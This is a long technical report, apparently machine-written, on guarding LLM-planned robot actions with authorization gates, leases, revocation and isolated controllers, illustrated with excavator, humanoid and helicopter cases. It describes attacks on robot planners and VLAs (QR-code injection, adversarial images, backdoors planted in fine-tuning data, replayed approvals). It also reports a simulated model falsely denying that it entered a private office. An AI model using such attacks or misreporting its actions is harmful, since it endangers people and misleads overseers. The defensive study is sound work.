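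AuthGuard-R can avoid some of this difficulty when the operator names everything in advance, because it only has to check that a destination matches the signed one. It has less of an advantage on an errand such as "take this to whichever station is open", where the destination has to come from an outside source. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that strict rules can make a system fail many ordinary tasks of this kind. On tasks that drew values from outside sources, CaMeL with its policies cut successful attacks on Qwen3.6-27B from 93% to under 1%, but completed 44% of ordinary tasks, compared with 90% without a defence. Their own system, which uses a language model to decide which sources may set which values, completed 83% and let 9% of attacks through.

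The remaining assumption is that the robot's reported state is accurate. Chepuri and Srivastava give the example of a robot whose positioning software reports Room 101 when it is really in Room 103. The gate then approves the delivery in the wrong room, with a valid signature and the right destination on record. An attacker who can falsify the state, for example with forged laser scans like those in the RIPA experiments, doesn't need to change the mission.

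## An excavator whose permission can be withdrawn mid-movement

Chepuri and Srivastava's AuthGuard-R gate checks each action before it starts, but a heavy machine can do a lot of damage if it keeps moving after its permission ends. In *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion*, an October study, Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues (2026) simulated a 30-tonne excavator that receives its work orders through a language model. The excavator has filled its bucket and is swinging towards a dump site when the operator closes the site. The operator approved the movement only seconds earlier, and the movement is mechanically sound. Unless some program checks the permission again, the excavator empties its bucket into the closed site.

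The proposed remedy, execution-bound authorization, ties the operator's permission to one exact movement. A gate rechecks the permission when the movement starts, and a monitor keeps checking it until the movement ends. If the operator withdraws permission partway, the excavator has to stop without spilling its load or straining its machinery.

### The gap between checking and acting

Acting on a check that has gone out of date is a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) describes it as a race in which a system checks a condition, but the condition changes before the system acts on the result. In a classic attack on an operating system, a program checks a file, and the attacker swaps the file before the program uses it.

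Language models widen the gap because they take time to answer. In one set of software tasks, Lilienthal and Hong measured an average of 1.7 seconds between a check and the action that relied on it. Merging both steps into a single tool cut this to 0.07 seconds. In a factory, waiting for a person can add to the delay. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a planner that decides to restart a stopped conveyor and waits for an operator to confirm. If someone pauses the line to clear a jam in the meantime, the command is still well formed, but the conveyor should no longer start.

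An attacker can use an approval after it has lapsed, or attach it to a different action. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, found one of these faults in each of 17 security advisories for three software-agent products, whose developers have since fixed the faults. In 12 of the advisories, the approval did not cover the action that the agent carried out. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after a change that should have ended it, such as a rewritten script or a stricter policy.

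A software service can close the gap between checking permission and acting on it by doing both in one indivisible operation. Santos-Grueiro tested this with agents that fixed bugs and then tried to publish the code after its owner had revoked approval. A service that checked only whether the code and its destination were unchanged accepted all 12 revoked publications, while one that also checked approval at the moment of publication accepted none. An excavator can't swing and dump in one indivisible operation. The dump begins 11.3 seconds after the movement starts, and the operator may close the site at any point before or during the dump.

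### What the lease covers

The operator first issues a mission contract, much like AuthGuard-R's signed mission, that lists the permitted dump sites, skills and numerical limits. The operator also issues a capability that expires, can grant no more than the contract does, and can be withdrawn. The planner then proposes a skill, a destination, a target point and a speed.

Trusted software turns this proposal into an exact motion, which specifies the angles of the swing, boom, arm and bucket at every moment. Another program checks samples of the motion against the limits of the joints, hydraulic cylinders and oil flow. If the mission and physical checks both pass, the gate issues a lease, a short-lived permission to use that motion once.

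| What the lease contains | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Hash of the proposed action | Changing the destination or speed after approval |
| Hash of the exact motion | Substituting another path |
| Hash of the mission contract | Acting on an approval from an older contract |
| The operator's capability | Acting after the operator has withdrawn permission |
| Measured position and a tolerance | Starting from somewhere else |
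| Request number and nonce | Using the lease twice or for another request |
| Issue and expiry times | Saving the lease for later |

A message authentication code covers the whole lease. Only the holder of a secret key can compute this tag, so the gate can detect any alteration.

Dispatch is the moment when the gate releases the motion to the controller. Just before it, the gate takes these steps:

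1. It confirms that the lease is genuine, unexpired and unused.
2. It compares the action, the motion and the current contract with the hashes in the lease.
3. It repeats the authorization check, including whether the capability is still valid.
4. It measures the joints and confirms that they are within the tolerance.
5. It marks the lease as used and releases the motion.

The gate locks its own records and the revocation records from the start of these checks until dispatch, so a site closure takes effect either before the checks or after dispatch. The gate doesn't repeat the physical check, because the hash shows that the motion hasn't changed.

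Binding the lease to a specific motion matters when a contract permits several destinations. Suppose the contract allows dumping at both the main site and pad B, and the operator has approved a trip to the main site. An attacker then uses that approval to present a motion towards pad B. A check of the mission alone would allow the motion because pad B is a permitted destination. The lease fails because the motion's hash does not match that of the approved motion.

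### A tolerance for joint drift

A full bucket drifts slightly as it hangs. In the simulations, about a second passed between approval and dispatch, and the joints moved in all 52 delayed dispatches, by at most 0.0033 radians (about 0.2°). A gate that required exactly the same position as at approval would have blocked them all.

Heydari Shahna and colleagues instead calculate how much drift the motion can absorb. In simplified form, the tolerance is

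ρ = min over all samples k of min(joint margin, stroke margin / ℓ) − v̄Δτ/2,

or zero if the result is negative. The joint margin is the distance from the nearest joint limit. The stroke margin is the distance from the end of a hydraulic cylinder's travel, and dividing by ℓ converts it into a joint angle. The last term allows for movement between samples, where v̄ is the highest joint speed and Δτ is the longest interval between samples.

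This gave tolerances of 0.096 to 0.115 radians, or 5.5° to 6.6°, at least 29 times the largest measured drift. The calculation keeps the machine from reaching the end of its own travel but does not account for the distance to a worker or a wall. If the bucket is eight metres from the swing axis, a swing error of 0.1 radians moves it 0.8 metres, which might be harmless in an open pit but dangerous beside a truck.

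### Supervision and the checked stop

Security researchers have long proposed checking permission during use as well as beforehand, an idea that *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) traces to usage control, or UCON. The excavator's monitor rechecks permission every 10 milliseconds of simulated time. It ends the permission and then requests a stop if the capability expires, the operator revokes it, the contract changes, or any joint strays from the planned motion by more than ρ.

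For each joint, the stop is a polynomial in time with six coefficients. Three of them make its position, speed and acceleration match the planned motion at the moment of interruption, which avoids a jolt. The other three bring the joint to rest at a chosen endpoint. For a joint moving at a steady speed v, a stop that lasts T seconds has

stopping angle = vT/2 and peak braking = 1.5v/T.

Suppose the excavator is swinging at 0.4 radians (23°) per second and may brake at no more than 0.3 radians per second squared. Stopping takes at least two seconds, during which the machine swings another 23°. Heydari Shahna and colleagues' software tries stopping times from 0.5 to 8 seconds and uses the first that satisfies the limits on joint angles, cylinder travel, oil flow and acceleration.

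If the bucket would come to rest tipped too far forward, the stop also curls it back to the angle used for carrying soil. The excavator then holds its position. If the operator reopens the site, the gate must approve a new motion and issue a new lease, because the old one cannot resume.

### The 672-case suite

The researchers tested the gate with 552 attacks and 120 harmless requests. The attacks came from 23 families with 24 variants each, and included withdrawn permissions, substituted targets and replaced contracts.

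| Gate | Unauthorised dispatches |
|---|---|
| No checks | 504 |
| Physics alone | 504 |
| Mission limits alone | 240 |
| Mission limits and physics | 240 |
| Full check at approval, but only the token's authenticity, expiry and single use at dispatch | 120 |
| Full method | 0 |

The other 48 attacks could not produce an unauthorised dispatch under any of the gates. Some aimed at a hazardous target that the mission allowed, and the rest tried to write directly to the actuators. A physics check alone stopped none of the unauthorised motions because they were mechanically feasible.

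The full method accepted all 120 harmless requests. A version that required exactly the same state at dispatch also stopped every attack, but it refused 24 harmless requests in which the bucket's tip had drifted 4 millimetres, within the 10 allowed.

Removing one part of the method at a time showed which attacks depended on it:

| Change to the full method | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No freshness check | 72 |
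| No provenance check | 48 |
| No revocation check | 48 |
| No binding to the approved action and motion | 48 |
| No scope check | 24 |
| Static permissions | 24 |

Every figure in these two tables is a multiple of 24, the number of variants in a family. Whole families seem to have succeeded or failed together, so the suite is closer to 23 separate tests than to 552. The researchers also ran a program that revised its attacks based on why the gate had rejected them. All 5,120 of its attempts against the full method failed, but it broke every other configuration except the one that required an exact match.

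Another test used two small language models as planners, the 0.5 and 3 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Each received 30 prompts containing an attack, under each of two sets of instructions. With no checks, 29 or 30 of every 30 prompts led to an unauthorised command, and with physics checks alone, 26 or 27 still did. Checking mission limits as well as physics blocked all the unauthorised commands and accepted every harmless one, which left none for the lease to stop.

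The lease helps when a command is permitted but its approval has lapsed or belongs to another motion. In 32 such tests with an unloaded excavator, the mission limits and physical check let every invalid request through, while the full method stopped all 32. An engineer with limited time should build the mission limits and physical check first. The lease becomes important if an attacker can delay, replay or alter requests after approval, or if the operator may change permissions while a request is waiting.

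### Closing the site before and during the movement

In simulations with soil, the excavator carried between 1,032 and 1,719 kilograms. When the operator closed the site half a second after approval, before dispatch, the gate with mission limits and physics still let the excavator deliver the full load there. The gate had repeated its checks at dispatch, but they evidently did not account for the closure. Under the full method, the excavator held the load until the site had reopened and the gate had issued a new lease, then dumped it.

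For each of four digging cases, the researchers then closed the site at ten moments between 0.8 and 17.3 seconds after dispatch and compared several responses. In the table, the worst spills come from closures during the dump, and the last three columns come from closures during the swing.

| Response to the closure | Most soil in the closed site | Time to settle | Swing back | Peak swing torque, as a share of the limit |
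|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 1.23 m³ | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable |
| Freeze the motion | 0.24 m³ | 6.3 s | 24.9° | 102% |
| Checked stop without curling the bucket | 0.51 m³ | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Checked stop with curling | 0.33 m³ | 2.1 s | 0.05° | 74% |

Freezing and the full checked stop both kept soil off the closed site whenever the closure came before the dump began. Once the bucket was tipping, neither could recover soil already in the air. At most 0.12 cubic metres left the bucket after the full stop began, so most of the 0.33 cubic metres had probably left before then.

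Freezing spilled less, probably because the bucket stopped opening sooner. But it commanded the swing drive to stop a heavy, moving machine instantly. The drive ran at its limit for up to 3.2 seconds, and the excavator overshot and swung back by almost 25°. Anyone standing behind the bucket would have been in its path. The checked stop uses one duration for all four joints. Stopping the bucket quickly and the swing gradually might combine the advantages of both methods, but the researchers did not test this.

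### Why withdrawing permission is also a control problem

A swinging excavator has momentum, so refusing further commands does not stop it immediately. A planned stop has to replace the movement that lost permission, and that stop needs its own limits. In the tests, the planned stop covered up to 33° of swing, which would carry a bucket eight metres from the axis about 4.6 metres. The listed checks on the stop do not include clearance to people or objects, so an excavator could keep soil out of a closed site while stopping and still hit someone who has walked into its path.

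*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) explains that cutting the power, which engineers call Stop Category 0, safely stops many industrial machines but would make a walking humanoid fall over. For a Unitree G1 EDU, the researchers therefore used a controlled stop, in which the robot stays powered and keeps its balance. They could build the sensors and the safety computer from certified parts, but the robot's own balancing software had to carry out the stop. Olivier Laflamme gained root access to the computer that runs the same model's movement, so an attacker could potentially block such a stop.

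Withdrawing access can also remove something a safe response needs. In *Safety-Aware Zero Trust Enforcement for IoT and Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lotto, Brighente and Conti (2026) separate permission to send commands from permission to supply measurements. They estimate the harm a restriction would add and weigh it against the remaining risk of attack, instead of assuming that the strictest response is the safest. On the excavator, an operator can withdraw permission to dump, but stopping the movement still requires the joint readings and the hydraulic controller.

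In *NavGPT-3*, Zhou, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested withdrawing permission on a physical robot, a Unitree Go2. Each movement command carries the version number of the permission behind it. When the laser scanner detects an obstacle, the software revokes the permission and raises the number, so late commands from the planner or the navigation model should fail. Zhou and colleagues compared revoking permission immediately with queuing the alarm until the next regular control step. They also varied whether the planner could reason while the robot moved. Each row covers 30 trials per measurement.

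| Planning and movement | Alarm | Missed stops | 95th-percentile time to halt | Trials with an outdated command accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In turn | Queued | 7 | 1.84 s | 8 |
| In turn | Immediate | 2 | 0.42 s | 3 |
| At the same time | Queued | 5 | 1.31 s | 6 |
| At the same time | Immediate | 0 | 0.18 s | 1 |

Immediate revocation helped in both arrangements. No stops were missed in 30 trials, but the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%, and one outdated command got through even in the best arrangement. The tests involved obstacles rather than a hostile planner, and they used a robot dog, which is far easier to stop than a loaded excavator.

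### The time needed to compute a stop

The simulation paused the excavator while the software calculated each stop, which left out a median delay of 142 milliseconds. In that time, a real excavator swinging at 0.4 radians per second would turn another 3.3°, moving a bucket eight metres from the swing axis by about 45 centimetres. The software would therefore have calculated the stop from a position the excavator had already left. The formal guarantee allows for a computing delay but doesn't specify how long it is, and it applies only if the search finds an acceptable stop, as it did every time in these tests.

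One remedy is to plan a stop before it is needed. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes a safety shield that does this for robot arms. Before each step, the shield adds a complete stopping movement to the intended movement and verifies the two together. If the check fails, the robot carries out the last stopping movement that passed.

The lease fixes the excavator's whole motion in advance, so the software could prepare stops along the route. Each stop takes 142 milliseconds to prepare, so preparing one for every tenth of a second in a 20-second motion would take about 28 seconds. That is too long to wait before every dump, so the software would have to run faster or prepare the stops during the movement. A fallback controller like the one in the Simplex design, discussed later, would also need to be ready before the main controller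 failed.

None of the tests used a real excavator. The group's related motion controller, described in *IL-ACT* (2026), was also tested in simulation, with difficulties including delayed hydraulic response and sensor noise. Hydraulic delays could lengthen the stop or spill more soil.

### What the gate has to trust

The method assumes that the operator, the motion generator, the physical checker, the clock, the sensors, the gate and the controller are trustworthy. An attacker who corrupted the generator could label a motion towards pad B as a trip to the main site. The gate would then issue a valid lease for the wrong motion, and the hash would prevent the motion from being corrected. False joint readings could hide a dangerous deviation. The gate must also be the only route to the actuators.

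A closure must also reach the gate promptly. D'Agati and colleagues tested gates that checked a copy of a factory's state and found that they missed pauses arriving from a few to more than 100 milliseconds after a command was submitted. Only a check inside the controller that owned the state prevented this. The excavator's gate avoids the problem when closures are entered directly into its locked revocation records. If the operator closes a site in separate planning software that updates those records later, the excavator can still start moving before the update.

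Revocation can also be too broad. The monitor stops the excavator after any change to its contract, so closing an unrelated site in the same contract could interrupt a legitimate dump. D'Agati and colleagues found that using one version number for the whole system could cancel every valid command when unrelated information changed. Tracking only the conditions a command depended on avoided this, but the system's workload grew with the number of conditions.

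Under all these checks, a hostile planner could still choose the least convenient permitted spot within an open site. It could also propose nothing after a stop, leaving more than a tonne of soil hanging from the arm until a person intervened.

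## Gemini Robotics: when the low-level controller also takes instructions in language

The excavator's gate can compare one motion with another because ordinary software turns the planner's request into exact joint angles before the machine moves. In some newer robots, the planner instead writes a short sentence, and a second neural network, called a vision-language-action model (VLA), converts the sentence and the camera images directly into movement. A gate between the two models receives a phrase such as "put the cup down", with no destination, height or force to check.

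In Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models, the low-level controller also takes instructions in language. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) introduced the newest VLA in the line on 10 November 2026. Google DeepMind's product page, also titled *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, says it can control anything from a tabletop robot to a full humanoid. In a pilot with Mercedes-Benz, a Gemini planner tracked the workflow while the VLA moved the hands and arms of an Apollo 2 humanoid. Google put the success rate for picking and packing at 96%, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026).

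### From a packed suitcase to a moving gripper

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the technical report on an earlier version, explains the division of work with the example of packing for a trip to London:

1. The planner looks up the traveller's itinerary and a weather forecast, then decides which clothes to pack.
2. It sends the VLA an instruction in ordinary words, such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage".
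3. The VLA divides this into pieces that take a few seconds each, such as picking up the jacket from the wardrobe.
4. It carries out each piece directly, or first writes down simpler motions, such as moving the gripper to the left.

In July 2026, Google released the planner Gemini Robotics ER 2, where ER stands for embodied reasoning. Its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), lists text, images, video and audio as inputs and text as the only output. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) is the model card for a smaller VLA that runs on the robot. The model takes text, images and readings of the robot's joints, and outputs numbers that set the robot's actions.

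Both models therefore receive images of the surroundings. A misleading sign can change the sentence that the planner writes, or it can affect the VLA directly. A gate on the planner's sentence covers only the first case.

The same planner can also work with a conventional controller. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes connecting it to Spot, a Boston Dynamics robot dog, through Spot's programming interfaces for navigation and arm movement. Spot then fetched a packet of popcorn on request. A call to a navigation function normally has a separate field for the destination, so a gate could compare that field with the operator's order, as AuthGuard-R does. If the planner instead sent a VLA the sentence "fetch the popcorn", the gate would have the object's name but no information about the route, the grip or the delivery location.

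Designers accept this loss because a VLA can do things nobody has programmed. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a five-fingered hand tying knots and sealing a ziplock bag. The hand can move in 22 independent ways, so writing a typed command for every finger position in a knot would be tedious.

### How an attacker can reach the VLA

Write u for the sentence, o for the camera image and q for the joint readings. The VLA computes an action π(u, o, q). If a gate lets through only the sentences in a permitted set U(m) for mission m, the worst harm from one action is

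max H(π(u, o, q), s), taken over all u in U(m) and every image o that the attacker can produce.

The earlier bound covered a fixed set of commands. The bound here also depends on how the VLA responds to a doctored image, and nobody can list those responses in advance. If the VLA controls a humanoid "from feet to fingertips", as Google puts it, the possible actions may include almost anything the joints can do.

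The simplest attack is to ask the model to do something dangerous. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes RoboHarm, a benchmark that Robocurve published in September. Researchers gave control of real two-armed robots to two general-purpose models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and one robot model, MolmoAct2, and repeatedly asked them to perform five dangerous tasks. In 300 trials the models explicitly refused 22 times, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. If Robocurve divided the trials evenly, that model refused that task all 20 times, and the other 280 trials produced only two refusals.

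In a trial without a refusal, the robot may still not complete the stabbing, since its arm can fail to carry out the movement. Counting refusals is also a poor test for VLAs that output only numbers, such as On-Device 2, because they have no way to state a refusal, though they could keep the arm still.

An attacker who cannot speak to the robot may still be able to put something in front of its camera. BT6's QR code at Black Hat changed the behaviour of a real Go2 that had Gemini Robotics-ER as its planner. An attack on a VLA may not need words, because neural networks that process images can react strongly to patterns that a person would take for decoration. A filter that looks for written instructions would miss these patterns.

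An attacker can find such a pattern much more easily with a copy of the model, because they can calculate how each pixel affects the output. Google gives On-Device 2 only to selected testers, which makes copies harder to get. But the model runs on the robot, so someone with root access, like Laflamme had on the Unitree G1, might be able to copy it.

The third opening is the data used to adapt a VLA to a new robot. Parada says On-Device 2 typically needs fewer than 200 examples for a new two-armed robot, so ten tampered examples would make up at least 5% of the set. That may be enough to plant a backdoor, depending on the model and the training, so an owner who collects demonstrations from contractors should record who supplied each one.

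*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) catalogues several proposed defences for VLAs. SAFE monitors the network's internal signals for signs of failure. Ask Before You Act calls a person when the model's output is uncertain. BYOVLA alters or masks parts of the camera image. The survey lists the first two as tested only in simulation and BYOVLA as also tested on a real robot.

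Signs of failure and uncertainty are good for catching accidental errors but less reliable against an attacker, who can search for an image that makes the VLA assign high confidence to the wrong movement.

### Google's layers and their results

Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, which each have holes but together prevent accidents. The On-Device 2 card applies this idea by advising robot builders to use a reasoning model to judge whether a task is safe, low-level controllers to avoid collisions and manage balance and force, and safety mechanisms specific to the hardware. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card*, for the previous version, gave similar advice and named new jailbreaking techniques for robots as a risk.

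The best argument for the reasoning layer is that many dangers depend on meaning. In one of Google's examples, a model is given a video of a child near an electrical outlet, identifies the risk of a shock and calculates the last moment to intervene, which a speed limit cannot do. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) similarly argues that rule-based guards catch explicit hazards but struggle when the instruction is harmless and the danger develops during the task. These guards also respond by aborting the task, though it might be better to remove the hazard and continue.

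Google has published several measurements of what its models can do here:

| Test | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 82% |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Gemini 4 Argon | 99.5% |
| Finding the moment when an event happens in a video | Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 91.3% accuracy, average error 0.96 seconds |
| Sorting video frames into five levels of task progress | Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 57.4% accuracy |

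The two jailbreak figures suggest a large improvement, from about 18 successful attacks in 100 to one in 200. Retrying would still help an attacker, as it would against RoboGuard. At one success in 200, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. It is unclear whether the 99.5% figure applies to a working robot, because EconoTimes reports that Google described Argon as a simulation engine that helped it develop Gemini Robotics 2.5. On the same day, Google released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, an open benchmark of unsafe requests disguised as routine tasks, but did not say that the 99.5% was a score on it.

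The video results matter because the planner is supposed to detect when the VLA goes wrong. An arm moving at half a metre per second covers 48 centimetres in 0.96 seconds. That may be acceptable for deciding when to start the next step, but preventing a collision requires a faster and more exact sensor.

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* introduced Google's ASIMOV benchmark, a large collection of situations drawn partly from hospital injury reports. The best method, which gave the model a written set of rules, agreed with the desired judgement in 84.3% of cases. The newer ASIMOV-Agentic tests a planner that controls a robot. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, the planner must trigger a protective stop near people or after a hardware fault, refuse tasks that break operating rules, avoid sending unsuitable tasks to the VLA, and ask for human help when an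 instruction is ambiguous.

Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 stopped a humanoid when a person came near and restarted it only when the area was clear. In all these tests, though, the planner is the safeguard. A hostile planner would skip the stop, accept the forbidden task and never ask for help, so this layer would fail when the owner most needed it.

Google says the similar stopping feature in Gemini Robotics 1.5 is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The ER 2 card prohibits safety-critical uses and gives healthcare as an example, which would rule out the hospital robot with the medicine.

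### The case for limits outside the models

Popular AI cites RoboHarm to argue that refusals are a weak physical boundary and that the machine itself needs limits. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence for this view, although it did not study attacks. It tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written hypotheticals and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the hypotheticals, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot, and Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

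The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so these rates do not reflect everyday use. The results do show that a model can give the right answer about a danger described in words but fail to recognise the same danger through a camera. Safety training tested mainly in text may therefore provide much less protection on a robot.

Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 simulations, although it knew or suspected that it had. In those simulations, a gate that relied on the planner's report of where the robot had been would have received false information, even without an attacker.

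The Swiss cheese comparison also has a weakness against attackers. Suppose two layers each miss 5% of dangerous actions. If their misses are independent, both layers miss the same action 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05). If the same doctored image misleads both, that rate could be as high as 5%. A planner and a VLA that receive similar images and share much of their design and training are unlikely to fail independently.

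Google also recommends low-level controllers, so the two sides disagree less than they appear to, and neither would run a robot on a model's judgement alone. The more serious omission is a permission check. Google's layers cover dangerous tasks, collisions, balance and force, but none checks the task against an order that the planner cannot alter, such as AuthGuard-R's signed mission. ASIMOV-Agentic tests whether a planner obeys operating rules, but the planner enforces those rules on itself.

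### Where a gate can sit

A designer can put an independent check on the language instruction, on the motion the VLA proposes, or on the commands to the joints. For an order to put a cup on desk 3, the check has different information at each of these points.

| Position | What the gate can recognise | What it cannot recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | A forbidden task, object or place that the sentence names | How the VLA will carry it out |
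| Proposed motion | A path through a person or outside the permitted area, or a cup released in mid-air | What is in the cup |
| Joint commands | Excessive speed, force or joint angle | Which object the hand holds, and where it should go |

A gate that accepts free text has to interpret it, which probably requires another language model that an attacker can try to manipulate. In a safer design, the planner chooses an action, an object and a place from fixed lists, and an ordinary program checks the choices against the mission and writes the sentence for the VLA. With 12 actions, 30 objects and 10 places, the planner could request up to 3,600 different sentences, but an engineer would have only 52 entries to review.

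This restores much of the protection of typed commands, but the VLA loses its ability to follow unusual instructions. The VLA still has to find "the blue cup" in the camera image, and an attacker can leave a different blue cup on the table.

Such a check need not slow the robot down. ER 2 can work out the next step while the robot performs the current one, and the gate can run its check during that time too. Before releasing the sentence, the gate must repeat any check that may have gone out of date, as the excavator's gate does at dispatch.

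The 1.5 version of the VLA also writes its reasoning in words before it moves, which Google says lets people predict its next steps. A gate could read that text too, but nothing forces the movement to match it, so the text is more useful for investigating a mistake than for granting permission.

Many VLAs output a short series of actions at a time, so the gate can check the proposed motion before releasing it. Ordinary software can calculate the path of the arm and the object in its hand, then compare that path with a map and readings from an independent depth sensor. For "put the cup down", the gate can't determine where the cup would land until this check.

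An object dropped from a height h lands at a speed of √(2gh), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A cup released two centimetres above the desk lands at about 0.6 metres per second, and one released a metre above the floor lands at about 4.4. The sentence and the command to open the gripper could be identical in both cases.

The gate can check only a short stretch of motion at a time. If the series lasts one second and the hand moves at half a metre per second, the gate can check at most the next half metre. The VLA then receives new images and may output a different motion. There is therefore no complete motion to approve at the start, so the excavator's lease does not apply directly.

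The operator could instead approve a region and a set of conditions. For example, the operator might allow the hand to move for the next 20 seconds within a box around desk 3, at no more than 0.25 metres per second, and to open only within five centimetres of the desk. Before releasing each series of actions, the gate would check that it met those conditions and that the robot could still stop inside the box. A VLA completely controlled by an attacker could then knock over things on desk 3 but could not carry the cup elsewhere.

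These limits depend on accurate positions for the hand and the desk. They also don't cover what is in the cup, so a plan check with a memory, like PROTEA's, is still useful.

A gate on the joint commands receives everything that goes to the motors, whichever model or program sent it. It can run within the control cycle, and it needs no camera to enforce limits on speed, force and joint angle. A safety filter can also adjust a dangerous command instead of rejecting it.

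The gate has no information about the task. Suppose it limits the hand to a push of 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water. That push exerts a pressure of 0.1 megapascals when spread over a square centimetre of fingertip, which is harmless in most places on the body. The same push exerts 100 megapascals through a knife point of a tenth of a square millimetre. The joints move the same way in both cases, and a force limit low enough to make the knife safe would leave the robot unable to lift a cup.

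The gate therefore has to detect that the hand is holding a knife, using a signal that an attacker can't change with a sticker. A switch in the knife's slot in the rack would work. While the slot is empty, the gate could keep the arm inside a small area over the chopping board and stop it if a separate sensor detected a person within reach.

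## The Little Bird helicopter and the Simplex design: isolating the trusted controller

A gate protects a robot only if the planner cannot alter the gate. On Unitree's G1, an intruder with root access could have switched off any gate on the same computer. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which addressed this problem in vehicles. In its best-known test, attackers controlled part of a helicopter's software during a flight with a person on board.

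The helicopter was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, which weighs about two tonnes and can fly with or without a pilot. It has two computers, which divide the work much as a robot's planner and controller do. The mission computer communicates with the ground station, runs the camera and directs the route. The flight computer reads the sensors and keeps the aircraft stable.

### One program becomes several partitions

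DARPA first had a red team of professional penetration testers attack the original helicopter. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the team broke in within an hour, through configuration and memory faults in third-party components. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, a 2018 account from the project, the team could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere. The mission computer ran a single 87,000-line program on Linux, and nothing in that program stopped an intruder from moving between its parts.

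Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the mission computer. In simplified form, they took three steps:

1. They moved the old software, Linux included, into a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer. Underneath it they put seL4, a very small kernel (the core of an operating system, which controls memory and hardware). This step added no security by itself.
2. They split the software into partitions that could communicate only through a few narrow channels.
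3. They rewrote the most critical parts in Ivory, a programming language that rules out common memory errors. These parts handled the ground link, the cryptography and the mission. The camera software stayed on ordinary Linux in its own partition, and the engineers expected it to have flaws.

Trustworthy Systems' project timeline, *SMACCM*, records a successful flight with seL4 on the mission computer in July 2015. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the tests that followed. The red team had six weeks and access to all the documents and source code. It attacked both the helicopter and a quadcopter with a similar design.

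| Test | Red team's starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original helicopter | Outside | Full control |
| Rebuilt vehicles | Outside | No way in |
| Rebuilt vehicles | Root access to the camera's Linux partition | Could disrupt the camera software, but could not leave the partition or affect the flight |
| Helicopter in flight, February 2017 | Malicious camera software and an infected USB device | Some subsystems compromised, safe flight unaffected |

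The last test simulated a dishonest supplier and a dishonest maintenance worker. The USB virus tried to spread from the data-logging software to the rest of the mission computer. The camera software tried to change the helicopter's waypoints to send it into airspace the testers had declared off limits.

The camera attack is the closer parallel to a hostile planner, because the camera had a legitimate influence on the route. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) explains that the camera could lock onto a point on the ground and calculate its coordinates, and the helicopter would circle it. The engineers could not cut the camera off, so the mission software checked its data, and a geofence overrode any command that would take the helicopter out of its permitted area. A hostile camera could presumably still have sent the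 helicopter to the wrong place inside the fence.

In its final report, the red team found no failure of isolation in the formally verified components and called the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack". DARPA's *HACMS* makes the stronger claim that nobody has hacked the system to this day. The programme assumed that the hardware worked correctly and did not try to prevent radio jamming. DARPA describes two test pilots at the controls, while the 2018 account describes one safety pilot who touched nothing, but these may be different flights.

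### What the kernel's proof covers

seL4 uses capabilities in Dennis and Van Horn's sense to control who may send a message, use a region of memory or stop another program. The camera partition had a capability for its channel to the mission software and none for the link to the flight computer. Root access let the red team change anything inside Linux, but Linux itself held only those few capabilities.

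The kernel's developers proved several properties with a computer-checked proof:

- The kernel's C code does what its specification says, and on some processors the proof extends to the compiled program.
- No component can ever gain more authority than the access policy gives it.
- No component can change data that the policy does not allow it to change.
- No component can read another's data without permission, leaving aside what it could infer from timing.

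The kernel has about 10,000 lines of C, and its proof has about 480,000 lines and took 11 person-years. The design therefore keeps the part that needs a proof small and leaves Linux unproved. Even the helicopter's flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without such a proof. Cofer and colleagues accepted this because the mission computer stood between it and the outside world.

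*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* and *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy* (2019) describe several of the proof's limits. As of 2019, it did not cover the kernel's start-up, and it used a simplified model of the memory hardware and caches. It also applies only to particular processors. In 2018 the full chain of proofs held for ARMv7, but the helicopter's original mission computer used an x86 chip, so a robot builder has to check which proofs apply to the robot's chip.

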